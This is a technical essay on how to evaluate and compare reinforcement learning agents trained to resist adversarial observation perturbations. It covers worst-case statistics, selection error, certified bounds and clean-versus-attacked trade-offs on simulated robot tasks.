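The average measures how well the agent would do against someone who picks one of the five attacks at random. Few real threats are like that. An attacker who can study the agent will use whichever attack works best against it, so the minimum is the right figure for that case. For a designer who worries only about noisy sensors, the random column is the right one.

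The minimum also has a drawback, since it ignores every result except one. For example, the 2025 results for Ant compare SA-PPO with BAR-PPO, a method that trains against a deliberately weakened attacker so that the agent can keep improving. SA-PPO scored higher under five of the six attacks, including SA-RL (4,227 to 3,367), and had a higher average over all six (4,387 to 4,160). But BAR-PPO scored higher under PA-AD (2,825 to 2,355), so it ranks first on the minimum. This ranking depends on a single uncertain comparison, because the gap of 470 points is about 1.9 standard errors. The minimum is still the correct measure if the worst case is what matters, but readers should be able to see how much the ranking depends on that one comparison.

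### What the other attack columns are for

For this reason, a results table should give the return under every attack as well as the minimum. Andam and colleagues do this, with a separate column for the worst result across attacks, and so does *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. The main comparison in the 2021 paper gave only the clean return and the lowest attacked return, so readers had to check the appendix to learn that feedforward ATLA did well on Hopper under RS.

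The separate columns can also show that a search for the strongest attacker failed, which the minimum alone cannot. A perfect SA-RL attacker would do at least as much damage as RS, but RS gave the lower return in 14 of the 24 rows in 2026. Some of these differences are tiny, but for RaC-Mono on Walker2d the gap was 441 points, so even the 600 SA-RL attackers trained against that agent did not include the best possible one.

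Full results let later researchers add a new attack without rerunning the old ones. Sun and colleagues did this when they tested PA-AD on the 2021 agents. The strongest version of ATLA stayed ahead of SA-PPO on all four robots, but its lead in minimum attacked return on HalfCheetah shrank from 1,778 points to 64.

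## What errors does taking the minimum introduce?

The lowest attacked return can be too high or too low. If the search misses the strongest attacker, the published figure is too high and the agent looks more robust than it is. Measured averages also vary by chance, and the lowest of many is usually one that came out low partly for that reason, which makes the agent look less robust.

Write $J_i$ for the true average return under attacker $i$, $\hat J_i$ for its measured average over $n$ episodes, and $J^*$ for the worst-case return. Then

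$$\min_i \hat J_i-J^*=\underbrace{\big[\min_i J_i-J^*\big]}_{\text{search error}}+\underbrace{\big[\min_i\hat J_i-\min_i J_i\big]}_{\text{selection error}}$$

The search error is never negative. The selection error is zero or negative on average, because the expected value of a minimum can't exceed the smallest of the expected values. Trying more attackers reduces the search error but makes it more likely that one of them gets a low average by chance.

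The search error has been much larger than the selection error wherever anyone has exposed it. PA-AD lowered the 2021 return of the SA-PPO agent on Ant by 3,800 points, while the selection error in a typical table is a few hundred points at most. A published minimum is therefore more likely to overestimate the worst-case return than to underestimate it. The selection error matters mainly in comparisons between methods, because it is larger for some agents than for others.

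### How far the lowest average falls below the truth

Suppose that $K$ attackers are equally strong, so the agent's true average return is $\mu$ under each of them. Each measured average differs from $\mu$ by a random error with standard error $\text{SE}=s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation over episodes. If the errors are independent and normal, the expected minimum is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i\hat J_i\big]=\mu-c_K\,\text{SE},\qquad c_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

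Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $x$. The integral gives the expected value of the largest of $K$ such draws, where $x$ is the value of the largest draw and the other $K-1$ fall below it. By symmetry, the expected value of the smallest draw is equally far below zero.

As a rough check without the integral, about one of 200 attackers should fall in the lowest 0.5% of the normal curve, which begins 2.58 standard errors below the mean. The exact value of $c_{200}$ is 2.75. The last three columns below give the resulting loss in points.

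| Attackers, K | $c_K$ | s = 1,000, 50 episodes | s = 40, 50 episodes | s = 1,000, 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 218 | 9 | 49 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 289 | 12 | 65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 355 | 14 | 79 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 388 | 16 | 87 |
| 2,328 | 3.48 | 492 | 20 | 110 |

With 200 attackers and 50 episodes, taking the minimum understates an erratic agent's return by about 390 points and a consistent agent's by about 16, even if their true returns are the same. The minimum therefore penalises methods whose agents have variable returns, whether or not evaluators intend it to. In the 2021 Hopper results from Zhang and colleagues, SA-PPO scored 1,076 ± 791 under SA-RL and feedforward ATLA scored 976 ± 40. If all 200 attackers had been equally strong, SA-PPO's score would be about 300 points too low and ATLA's about 16. SA-PPO's true lead could then be closer to 400 points than to the reported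 100.

The normal formula is only approximate when returns are a mixture of falls and full episodes. The Hopper from the earlier example, which earns 3,700 for a full episode and 600 for a fall, has a standard deviation of 930 whether it survives 10% or 90% of episodes, so the formula predicts the same loss of 361 points for 200 attackers. Counting falls exactly, with the binomial distribution, gives a loss of 288 points at 10% survival and 407 at 90%. The loss is smaller for the agent that usually falls because its average is already close to 600, the lowest it can be.

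### When the selection error is smaller

Equally strong attackers are an extreme case. Suppose instead that the attackers' true average returns follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The lowest measured average then lies about $c_K\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\text{SE}^2}$ below the average over all attackers, but only part of that distance reflects the attacker's real strength. The part due to luck is

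$$\frac{c_K\,\text{SE}^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\text{SE}^2}}$$

With $\sigma_A=500$, 200 attackers and the same erratic agent over 50 episodes, the minimum is 1,427 points below the average attacker's return. Real strength accounts for 1,321 points and luck for 106. If the attackers were equally strong, luck would account for 388. With 1,000 episodes instead of 50, luck accounts for only about 5 points. The error nearly disappears when one attacker is much stronger than the rest, because chance then rarely changes which attacker yields the lowest return.

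Using the same starting positions for every attacker can also help. A set of easy starts then raises all the averages, which doesn't affect the choice between attackers. If the errors of equally strong attackers have a correlation of 0.5, the loss falls by a factor of √0.5, from 388 to 274 points. In practice, the correlation depends on how long the starting position continues to matter after two different attackers begin to steer the robot.

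### Choosing on one set of episodes and scoring on another

Fresh episodes remove the selection error:

1. Run every attacker for a moderate number of episodes, such as 50.
2. Pick the attacker with the lowest average.
3. Run that attacker again, with new random seeds for the episodes.
4. Report only the new average and its standard error.

The new episodes were not used to choose the attacker, so their average is an unbiased estimate of that attacker's true effect. If the first round picked an attacker slightly weaker than the best one tried, the result will be a little too high. But an attacked return is only an upper estimate of the worst case, and scoring the attacker on new episodes lets us interpret it that way again.

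Testing 200 attackers for 50 episodes each takes 10,000 episodes, so running the attacker with the lowest average return for 1,000 fresh episodes adds only a tenth. If the standard deviation of returns is 1,000 points, the fresh average has a standard error of 32 points. Including that attacker's 50 old episodes would bring back some of the error from taking the minimum. If all the attackers were equally strong, the combined average would be about 18 points too low.

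When several attackers produce similar average returns, a laboratory can rerun the strongest five for 1,000 episodes each. Taking the lowest of the five new averages introduces an error of at most about 37 points on average. Running the attacker with the lowest new average for a third set of episodes removes this error.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Andam and colleagues describe a separate scoring round. The 1,000 episodes per attack in the 2026 results reduce the problem but don't eliminate it for agents with standard deviations near 2,000, such as RaC-Radial on Walker2d under RS. If each attack's score is an ordinary mean, taking the minimum over 2,328 equally strong attackers would lower such an agent's reported return by about 220 points.

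### The strongest attack can itself be uncertain

In the 2021 HalfCheetah results from Zhang and colleagues, feedforward ATLA's headline return was 2,170 ± 2,097, under the RS attack. Its return under the SA-RL attack was 2,709 ± 80. The standard errors are 297 and 11, so the 539-point gap is only 1.8 standard errors.

By the mixture estimate for this agent, about 15 of the 50 RS episodes were unharmed and the rest had returns near 816. If so, each additional unharmed episode would have raised the average return under RS by 92 points, and six more would have made SA-RL the strongest attack.

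The RS figure is also the lowest of 30 averages. If all 30 RS attackers were equally strong, the expected selection error would be 2.04 × 297, or about 606 points, and the true return under RS would be near 2,780. The same correction for 200 SA-RL attackers is 31 points, which gives 2,740. In this extreme case the two attacks are practically tied, and the agent's return under the strongest attack is almost 600 points above the headline figure of 2,170. If one RS attacker was much stronger than the others, 2,170 may be about right. Rerunning the best attacker from each family on fresh episodes would largely show which case holds, and a table could then name both attacks if their results remained close.

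### Unequal searches

The 2021 figures for RS come from 30 attackers per agent, and those for SA-RL from 100 to 200. SA-RL therefore had more chances to find a strong attacker, or one whose measured average was low by luck. If the true returns within each family have a standard deviation of 500, the best of 30 attackers lies about 1,020 points below its family's average, and the best of 200 about 1,370 below. A difference of 350 points between the RS and SA-RL columns could therefore come from the number of attackers alone. With 2,328 attackers, the best would lie about 1,740 points below the average.

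These are real gains in attack strength, and fresh scoring doesn't remove them. An agent tested against 30 attackers will usually look more robust than it would against thousands. A laboratory that searches harder for attacks on rival methods than for attacks on its own would bias the comparison in its favour, even without intending to.

Andam and colleagues report that earlier work searched over 30, 50 or 216 adversaries. Their main text describes each of their own 2,328 attackers as a different configuration, but the grids in their appendix contain only 776 configurations, each run with three seeds. Extra seeds broaden the search less than extra configurations would. They protect against an unlucky training run, but all three will probably fail if the configuration doesn't suit the agent.

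The count also does not reflect how long each attacker trained. In the 2026 experiments, each SA-RL and PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million steps, and each RS attacker trained for 200,000 or 1 million, depending on the setting. If an effective attack takes 10 million steps to learn, thousands of shorter runs may never find it.

### Curves of lowest return against search size

A search curve shows how the lowest return would have changed with fewer attackers. One way to draw it is to add attackers in the order they were trained, but then the curve depends on that order. Averaging over all possible subsets avoids this. Sort the $K$ returns so that $r_{(1)}$ is the lowest. The expected minimum of a random subset of $k$ attackers is

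$$L(k)=\sum_{j=1}^{K-k+1} r_{(j)}\,\frac{\binom{K-j}{k-1}}{\binom{K}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that attacker $j$ has the lowest return in the subset. For that to happen, the subset must include attacker $j$, and its other $k-1$ members must come from the $K-j$ attackers with higher returns.

Two hypothetical agents are each tested against five attackers. Agent A scores 1,200, 2,650, 2,700, 2,800 and 3,000, and agent B scores 1,200, 1,210, 1,220, 1,250 and 1,300.

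| Attackers tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2,470 | 2,095 | 1,785 | 1,490 | 1,200 |
| Agent B | 1,236 | 1,212 | 1,205 | 1,202 | 1,200 |

Both agents have the same minimum. Agent B's curve is almost flat, so more attackers of the same kind would probably change little. Agent A's curve is still falling by about 300 points per attacker because its result depends on a single success. A sixth attacker might lower it again, and if the search had omitted one attacker, the minimum could have been 2,650.

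In a search with thousands of attackers, removing one barely changes the curve, so it is more useful to compare the full search with half of it. A random half includes the best attacker only 50% of the time. If $L(K/2)$ is far above $L(K)$, the result depends on a few attackers. The curves also allow comparisons at equal search size. For example, the expected minimum for 30 attackers in a study with 2,328 can be compared with an older result from 30 attackers, provided the attack families and settings are similar.

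A curve can be misleading for two reasons. First, noise makes the lowest average keep falling as the number of attackers grows, even if all are equally strong. Going from 100 to 200 attackers lowers it by 0.24 standard errors, or 34 points for the erratic agent with 50 episodes. To avoid this, researchers can rank the attackers on one set of episodes and put their returns from a second set into the formula. Second, all the attackers may miss the same weakness, which more episodes can't fix. A flat curve for RS doesn't show what an attack that plans further ahead would find.

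### The average of per-episode minima

A different calculation takes the lowest return in each episode across all attackers, then averages these minima. It always gives a result at or below the usual one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i R_i\big]\;\le\;\min_i\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Suppose several attackers each topple a Hopper in half of their episodes, independently of one another, and the return is 600 if the Hopper falls and 3,700 if it doesn't. The average return is 2,150 under every attacker, so the minimum of the averages is also 2,150. But with two attackers, the Hopper stays upright against both in only a quarter of the episodes, so the average of the per-episode minima is 1,375. With ten attackers, it is 603.

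No real attacker in this example gets the return down to 603. In the calculation, the attacker for each episode is chosen after the episode's return is known, while a real attacker must commit to a strategy beforehand. The result can be lower than the true worst-case return, so it is no longer an upper estimate of that return.

The hindsight is less of a problem if the starting position decides which attacker succeeds. An attacker that sees the true state could then legitimately use one strategy for some starts and another for the rest. To estimate the value of such a combination, researchers can run every attacker several times from each starting state $s_0$, average the runs, and take the minimum for each state:

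$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i R_i\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\min_i \mathbb{E}[R_i\,|\,s_0]\big]\;\le\;\min_i\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Taking a separate minimum for each state gives a valid upper estimate of the worst case, and it can be tighter than the usual minimum. But each minimum is over a few noisy averages, which introduces its own selection error, so the attack chosen for each state also needs to be evaluated on fresh episodes.

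### Certified lower bounds

Attacks give only an upper bound on the worst-case return, but a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no permitted attacker can push the return below a certain value. If an agent scores 3,000 under the strongest attack found and has a certified lower bound of 2,500, its worst-case return lies between the two. The proof covers every permitted attacker, so it doesn't require a search for the strongest one.

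*CROP* (2021) defines such a bound for the total reward when the attacker may alter the observation at every step, and applies it to Q-learning, where the agent chooses from a finite list of actions. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, developed a bound that doesn't require the agent's actions to stay the same under attack. Their agent adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before acting. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent reaches some target return without an attack. Under any attack with total size $B$, that probability is at least

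$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

The noise hides the attacker's changes as long as they are small relative to the noise. For $p=0.9$, the guaranteed probability is 61% when $B=\sigma$ and 24% when $B=2\sigma$. Applying the formula to every possible target return gives a bound on the average return. Kumar and colleagues estimated the required probabilities from 10,000 episodes and allowed for sampling error, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence. The certificate applies only to the agent with added noise.

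On CartPole and a one-round version of Pong, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than an undefended agent's return under an actual attack. The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certified returns were too low or the attacks too weak, which is the usual problem when the certified return is far below the return under attack.

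The budget $B$ covers the whole episode: it is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. This makes the method hard to use at the budgets in the robot tables. On Hopper, an attacker may change 11 values by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps, for a total size of

$$0.075\times\sqrt{11\times1000}\approx 7.9$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, the guaranteed probability is practically zero. Even keeping $B/\sigma$ at 1 would require the agent to add noise about eight times as large as the normal variation of each observed value, which would hide almost all the information in its observations. On the older version of Ant, with 111 observed values, the total $B$ is about 50. Kumar and colleagues tested only one task with continuous actions, Mountain Car, which has two observed values and a single action. They also found that the certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong.

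Later methods improve the bound but do not remove this obstacle. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) calculates the lowest possible average directly, by optimising over all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one. This gives tighter bounds, but the method supports only discrete actions, as does *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), a training method for raising certified returns. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) points out that a continuous action is not guaranteed to stay exactly the same under a small attack, so the paper's certificate for smoothed PPO agents limits the range in which the action can lie.

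Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify lower bounds on a measure of return that gives bad episodes extra weight. For mild risk aversion, this measure is roughly the average return minus a multiple of the variance. On CartPole and Lunar Lander, which both have discrete actions, some risk aversion in training generally raised the certified bounds, while too much lowered them. Like Mu and colleagues, they tune the bound on a small sample of episodes and calculate the final certificate from a new, larger sample. Separating the samples in the same way removes selection error from attacked returns.

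The closest approach to the robot tables comes from Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*. Their method, CAROL, tracks ranges of values instead of single values. In their small example, the state starts at 1, the attacker may shift each observation by up to 0.5, and the agent's action equals what it observes. The reward and the average next state both equal the state plus the action:

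1. The first observation and action lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward lies between 1.5 and 2.5.
2. The next state has the same range, 1.5 to 2.5, and the attacker can widen the observation to between 1 and 3.
3. The second reward therefore lies between 2.5 and 5.5, and the total between 4 and 8.

The total is 6 without an attack, and the certified lower bound is 4. The range of the reward grew from 1 to 3 in a single step. On a robot, the ranges also have to pass through neural networks, which loosens the bound further at every step.

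Yang and colleagues used CAROL to certify agents on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, but with a budget of 1/255, about a nineteenth of the usual budget on Hopper. Even with this small budget, CAROL no longer gave a good bound once the horizon reached 10 steps on Ant or 20 on HalfCheetah, while a full episode has 1,000. The certificate also relies on a learned model of the simulator, which lowers the guarantee by a term proportional to $1-(1-\delta)^T$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the model's error exceeds its limit in one step and $T$ is the number of steps. In the experiments, $\delta$ was 0.1, so this factor is already 0.65 after 10 steps.

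CAROL's certified bounds were consistently better than those of SA-PPO and RADIAL, but attacked returns didn't always show this advantage. On Hopper, CAROL and SA-PPO scored almost the same under the MAD attack (3,201 and 3,214).

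## How should clean and attacked returns be weighed against each other?

Robust training often lowers an agent's clean return. One agent can then have the higher clean return and another the higher attacked return, and the choice between them depends on how often attacks happen and how harmful a failure would be. Dividing one return by the other doesn't settle the choice, and can even favour an agent whose clean and attacked returns are both lower.

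### What robust training costs

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compares ordinary PPO with adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO), which maximises the return under the strongest attacker instead of the clean return. The researchers trained 17 agents per method on each robot and picked a median agent using the clean return and four attacks that need less computation. They ran the other two attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, only on that agent. Each figure below is an average over 50 episodes, and "lowest" means the lowest of the six attacks' averages. BARPO is the general method behind BAR-PPO.

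| Robot | PPO, clean | PPO, lowest | ARPO, clean | ARPO, lowest | BARPO, clean | BARPO, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

ARPO's lowest return is far above PPO's on every robot, but its clean return is 32% lower on Hopper and 72% lower on HalfCheetah.

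In theory, this sacrifice can be unnecessary. The paper assumes that the attacker can show the agent only observations that call for the same best action as the true state. The policy that is best without an attack then still chooses the right action under every permitted attack, so it is also the best policy under attack. The usual limit on attacks, a box around the true observation, does not guarantee that the best action stays the same. A Hopper tilted slightly further may need a different torque, for example, so some of the trade-off on the robots may be unavoidable.

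The paper attributes the trade-off between clean and attacked returns to training. Gradient methods can stop at a poor local maximum, where no small change improves the objective. The strongest attacker lowers the objective most where the policy is fragile, which creates valleys in the objective between robust policies.

A small example with two states and two actions shows how an agent gets stuck. The attacker can show the agent either state. Always taking the first action is the best policy, with an average value of 1.03, while always taking the second is worth −0.65. The attacker can't hurt either policy, because the agent takes the same action whichever state it sees.

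Ordinary training escapes from the poor policy by using the first action more often in state 2, where it helps. Under attack, this change does harm because the attacker swaps the two states, so the agent uses the first action in state 1, where it hurts. Changing the policy in both states together also lowers the value at first, to about −0.94 by the paper's formulas, before it rises to 1.03. In the paper's illustration of such a problem, about a third of the starting policies end at a poor solution.

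BARPO replaces the strongest attacker in training with one that changes the agent's distribution over actions as much as possible, regardless of the effect on reward. It also adds the ordinary PPO objective. On Hopper and Walker2d, the resulting agents have higher clean and attacked returns than PPO. On HalfCheetah and Ant, their clean returns are 4% and 7% lower than PPO's, but their lowest attacked returns are thousands of points higher.

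The paper also tests the two changes separately. Adding only the ordinary objective to ARPO raises HalfCheetah's clean return from 1,412 to 4,997 and leaves its lowest return almost unchanged. Replacing only the attacker raises both returns on all four robots. ARPO therefore failed to find policies that were better on both returns. This supports the paper's account, although only the small example shows the valleys directly.

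### Why the relative drop misleads

The same paper measures robustness by the relative change in return:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{attacked return}-\text{clean return}}{\text{clean return}}$$

A value of 0 means that the attack does not reduce the return, and −1 means that it reduces the return to zero. Using the lowest attacked return, the value on Ant is −1.577 for PPO and −0.034 for ARPO (−0.036 when calculated from the printed returns). The paper reports this as a 98% improvement, although ARPO's clean return is 68% lower than PPO's.

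BARPO's ρ on Ant is −0.438, which looks much worse than ARPO's, although BARPO earns about 3,300 points more without an attack and 1,200 more under the strongest one. On all four robots, ARPO has the better ρ even though BARPO has the higher return both without an attack and under the strongest one.

In the September 2026 results from Andam and colleagues, RADIAL's return on HalfCheetah falls from 4,054 to 4,028 under attack, a drop of 0.6%. RaC-SA's falls from 4,983 to 4,802, a drop of 3.6%. RADIAL looks more robust by relative drop, but its return is more than 750 points lower than RaC-SA's both with and without the attack.

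An agent can score well on the ratio because it has little return to lose. A policy that ignores its observations always scores a perfect 0, even if it does nothing useful, and so does a Hopper that stands still through every attack. ARPO's Ant agent is partly like this. If it stays upright for a full episode, 1,000 of its 1,709 points come from the survival bonus, and its speed minus the penalties averages about 0.7 per step, compared with 4.4 for PPO.

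On Humanoid, ARPO scored 551 without an attack and 522 under RS, the strongest of the four attacks used there. PPO's clean return was 5,227. The task normally gives 5 points for each step the agent stays upright, so the ARPO agent probably fell after about 100 steps whether or not it was attacked. Its ρ of −0.05 is still better than BARPO's −0.09, even though BARPO scored 6,615 clean and 6,031 under RS.

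The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a bonus of 1 per step would add 1,000 to every return without changing the optimal policy. PPO's ρ would still improve from −1.04 to −0.87, and ARPO's from −0.24 to −0.14.

The ratio ρ is misleading when the clean return is near zero or negative. A HalfCheetah agent with a clean return of 20 and an attacked return of −80 has lost only 100 points, but its ρ is −5. If the clean return is −100 and the attacked return is −300, ρ is +2, which wrongly implies that the attack raised the return.

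Dividing by the absolute value of the clean return corrects the sign, but the ratio can still become very large when the clean return is near zero. Andam and colleagues use this version to set the tolerated loss in RaC-SA and RaC-Radial. An agent whose clean return is still near zero is therefore allowed almost no loss, so the constraint can be strictest before the agent has learned to run. This could be one reason a tighter tolerance sometimes produced a less robust agent in their experiments.

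Subtracting the attacked return from the clean return avoids division but still favours weak agents. On Ant, for example, ARPO loses 61 points under attack and BARPO loses 2,199.

### When an attack raises the return

The paper defines ρ as never positive, which is true for the worst-case return but not always for weaker attacks. On Hopper, the ARPO agent scored 2,101 ± 588 without an attack and 3,156 ± 528 under the critic attack, so its ρ is +0.50. The difference is about nine standard errors, too large to attribute to chance variation between episodes.

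A result like this is weak evidence about robustness. The critic's estimates of which actions were harmful may have been wrong, pushing the agent towards better ones. The clean gait may also have been poor enough for a small perturbation to improve it, which is plausible here because ARPO's objective scores the agent on altered observations rather than true ones. An evaluation error, such as normalising observations differently in the two conditions, could produce the same result and is worth ruling out.

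In other cells, the attack seems to have made an unreliable agent more consistent. RADIAL's Hopper agent in the same paper scored 3,254 ± 714 without an attack and 3,706 ± 11 under the critic attack, perhaps because the perturbation prevented its occasional falls.

An unusually low clean return can inflate ρ, which partly explains the near-perfect score of ARPO's Ant agent. The agent scored 1,709 ± 564 without an attack but 2,026 ± 38 with random noise on its observations. Its lowest return, 1,648, is 4% below the first figure but 19% below the second.

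In their work on importance sampling, Andam and colleagues use a loss function that ignores a similar oddity during training, where the estimated worst-case return exceeds the clean return. They attribute these cases to exploration early in training, but that explanation doesn't apply once training is over.

### The share of attacked episodes at which two agents break even

Suppose an attacker interferes in a share $q$ of all episodes and only the average return matters. Agent A has clean return $C_A$ and attacked return $W_A$, so its overall average is $(1-q)C_A+qW_A$. If A is better without an attack and B is better with one, the two averages are equal when

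$$(1-q)(C_A-C_B)=q\,(W_B-W_A)$$

Solving for $q$ gives the break-even share:

$$q^*=\frac{C_A-C_B}{(C_A-C_B)+(W_B-W_A)}$$

Below $q^*$ agent A earns more, and above it agent B does. For PPO and ARPO, using the lowest attacked returns:

| Robot | Clean return lost with ARPO | Attacked return gained | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 980 | 922 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 2,567 | 934 | 73% |
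| HalfCheetah | 3,636 | 1,292 | 74% |
| Ant | 3,672 | 4,755 | 44% |

ARPO therefore beats PPO on Ant only if attacks hit at least 44% of episodes, and on HalfCheetah only if they hit 74%. According to the paper, strong malicious attacks are comparatively rare in real applications, which on this calculation counts against ARPO. BARPO overtakes PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant when attacks hit only about 6% of episodes, and it is ahead on Hopper and Walker2d at any share.

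Unlike ρ, the break-even share doesn't change if every return rises by the same amount. But errors in the attacked returns do affect it. If a better attacker lowered ARPO's lowest return on Ant by another 1,000 points, the break-even share would rise from 44% to 49%.

A safety-critical user may reject the whole calculation, because the reward leaves out most of what makes a failure bad. A simulated Hopper that falls stops collecting points, while a real robot that falls may break or injure someone. If each attacked episode with the PPO agent on Ant caused damage worth 20,000 points, and ARPO's agent caused none, the break-even share would fall from 44% to 13%.

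The share of attacked episodes, $q$, may also depend on the agent, because someone who discovers that an agent runs backward on command has a reason to attack it more often. A user who can't treat $q$ as fixed may prefer to set a minimum acceptable attacked return and choose the agent with the highest clean return among those that meet it. Even then, the average attacked return can exceed the minimum despite a few disastrous episodes.

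Schott and colleagues build the same arithmetic into training through a parameter α, which limits the attacks used and also sets the weight on normal performance. Roughly, the agent switches to a safer action when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1−α) times the loss in normal conditions, which is the break-even rule with $q=1-\alpha$. Their best results on HalfCheetah came from training with α = 0.6, or a 40% weight on the worst case, but this value is not an estimate of how often attacks occur.

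### Pairs and trade-off plots

A table that gives both the clean return and the lowest attacked return lets readers apply their own value of $q$. Both returns have to come from the same agent, because if they come from different checkpoints, there may be no single trained agent that achieves both.

Most methods also have a setting that trades one return for the other, so a single pair shows only one of the available compromises. The 2025 paper gives results for three weights on BARPO's robustness term:

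| Weight | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, lowest | Ant, clean | Ant, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,133 | 749 | 5,596 | 439 |
| 0.3 | 4,837 | 3,181 | 5,557 | 1,413 |
| 1.0 | 3,843 | 3,436 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

On HalfCheetah, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers clean return by 296 points and raises attacked return by 2,432. Raising it further to 1.0 lowers clean return by another 994 points and raises attacked return by only 255. The middle setting is therefore the best of the three when attacks hit between about 11% and 80% of episodes. On Ant, the highest weight is best once attacks hit more than 27% of episodes. Hopper has no trade-off among these settings because 0.3 gives the highest clean and attacked returns.

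Agents are easier to compare when each is plotted as a point, with clean return on the horizontal axis and lowest attacked return on the vertical axis. An agent above and to the right of another is better at any attack share, so the other can be discarded. The remaining agents form the trade-off curve.

Applied to the 2026 HalfCheetah results from Andam and colleagues, this removes five of the eight methods:

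| Remaining method | Clean | Lowest | Best for attack shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 3,728 | below 38% |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 | 4,670 | 38% to 73% |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | above 73% |

RaC-Radial ranks seventh of eight by lowest return, but it has the highest clean return and would be the best choice if attacks were uncommon. On Hopper, RaC-Radial ranks first by lowest return, but plain SA scores 938 points more without an attack and only 359 fewer under the strongest one, so RaC-Radial has the higher average return only if more than 72% of episodes are attacked. Break-even shares like this one are approximate, because the published figures are interquartile means and the formula requires ordinary means.

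### Curves over the perturbation budget

A trade-off plot of clean against attacked return assumes a single perturbation budget, ε. A curve of attacked return against ε starts at the clean return, where ε is zero, and shows how quickly performance falls as the budget grows. If two agents' curves cross, the agent that does better at the standard budget does worse at some others.

Schott and colleagues drew such curves for HalfCheetah agents trained normally and then fine-tuned under attack. Agents fine-tuned at one fixed perturbation size were robust mainly near that size and did comparatively poorly against much smaller or larger perturbations. Varying the size at random during training gave robustness over a wider range. Their own method, with α = 0.6, did better still at every size tested and kept a higher clean return. A table covering only one perturbation size would have favored whichever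 fixed-size agent had trained closest to that size.

The evidence is limited because the experiment used three training seeds per setting and the attack behind these curves takes only one gradient step through a critic. A learned attacker might lower the curves by different amounts. The attack's budget limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each observed value, so its ε values don't correspond to those in the usual tables.

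A budget curve can also be used to check the attacks. Every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so the true worst-case return cannot rise as ε increases. If a measured curve rises by more than sampling error, the search at the larger budget missed an attacker found at a smaller one. Researchers can fix this by running the attackers from each budget at all larger budgets and keeping the lowest return at each budget.

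## Which statistics suit a comparison of robust training methods?

To compare two training methods, researchers need the mean attacked return over several independently trained agents of each, with an interval on the difference. The mean alone doesn't show how often an agent fails, so they also need a failure rate or an average of the worst episodes. Andam and colleagues instead use the interquartile mean (IQM), which comes from work on combining scores across many tasks and training runs. When applied to a single agent's episodes, the IQM can leave out every failure.

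### Tools for a handful of runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how far results from a few training runs can mislead. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows an algorithm only two to three hours of play per game. They trained five published algorithms 100 times each, then sampled three, five or ten of these runs at a time to see what a smaller study would have found.

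Most earlier papers reported the median over games of each game's average score. This median varied so much between small sets of runs that some published values were far too high or too low. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. The median was also biased. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival. A reliable median took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers often assume are enough.

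The paper recommends these four tools:

| Tool | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| IQM | Pool the scores of all runs on all tasks, drop the lowest and highest quarters, average the rest | How well does the method typically do? |
| Stratified bootstrap interval | Redraw the runs of each task at random with replacement, recompute the summary, repeat thousands of times, keep the middle 95% of results | How much might the summary change with new runs? |
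| Performance profile | For every threshold τ, plot the share of runs that score above τ | How are the scores distributed? |
| Probability of improvement | Find the chance that a run of X beats a run of Y on each task, then average over tasks | How likely is X to beat Y on a random task? |

The interquartile mean (IQM) has narrower confidence intervals than the median because it averages the middle half of the scores, while the median depends on only one or two tasks. An algorithm can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median.

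Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to other benchmarks and found many claimed advances doubtful. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements were only 50% to 70% likely.

### How many agents are enough?

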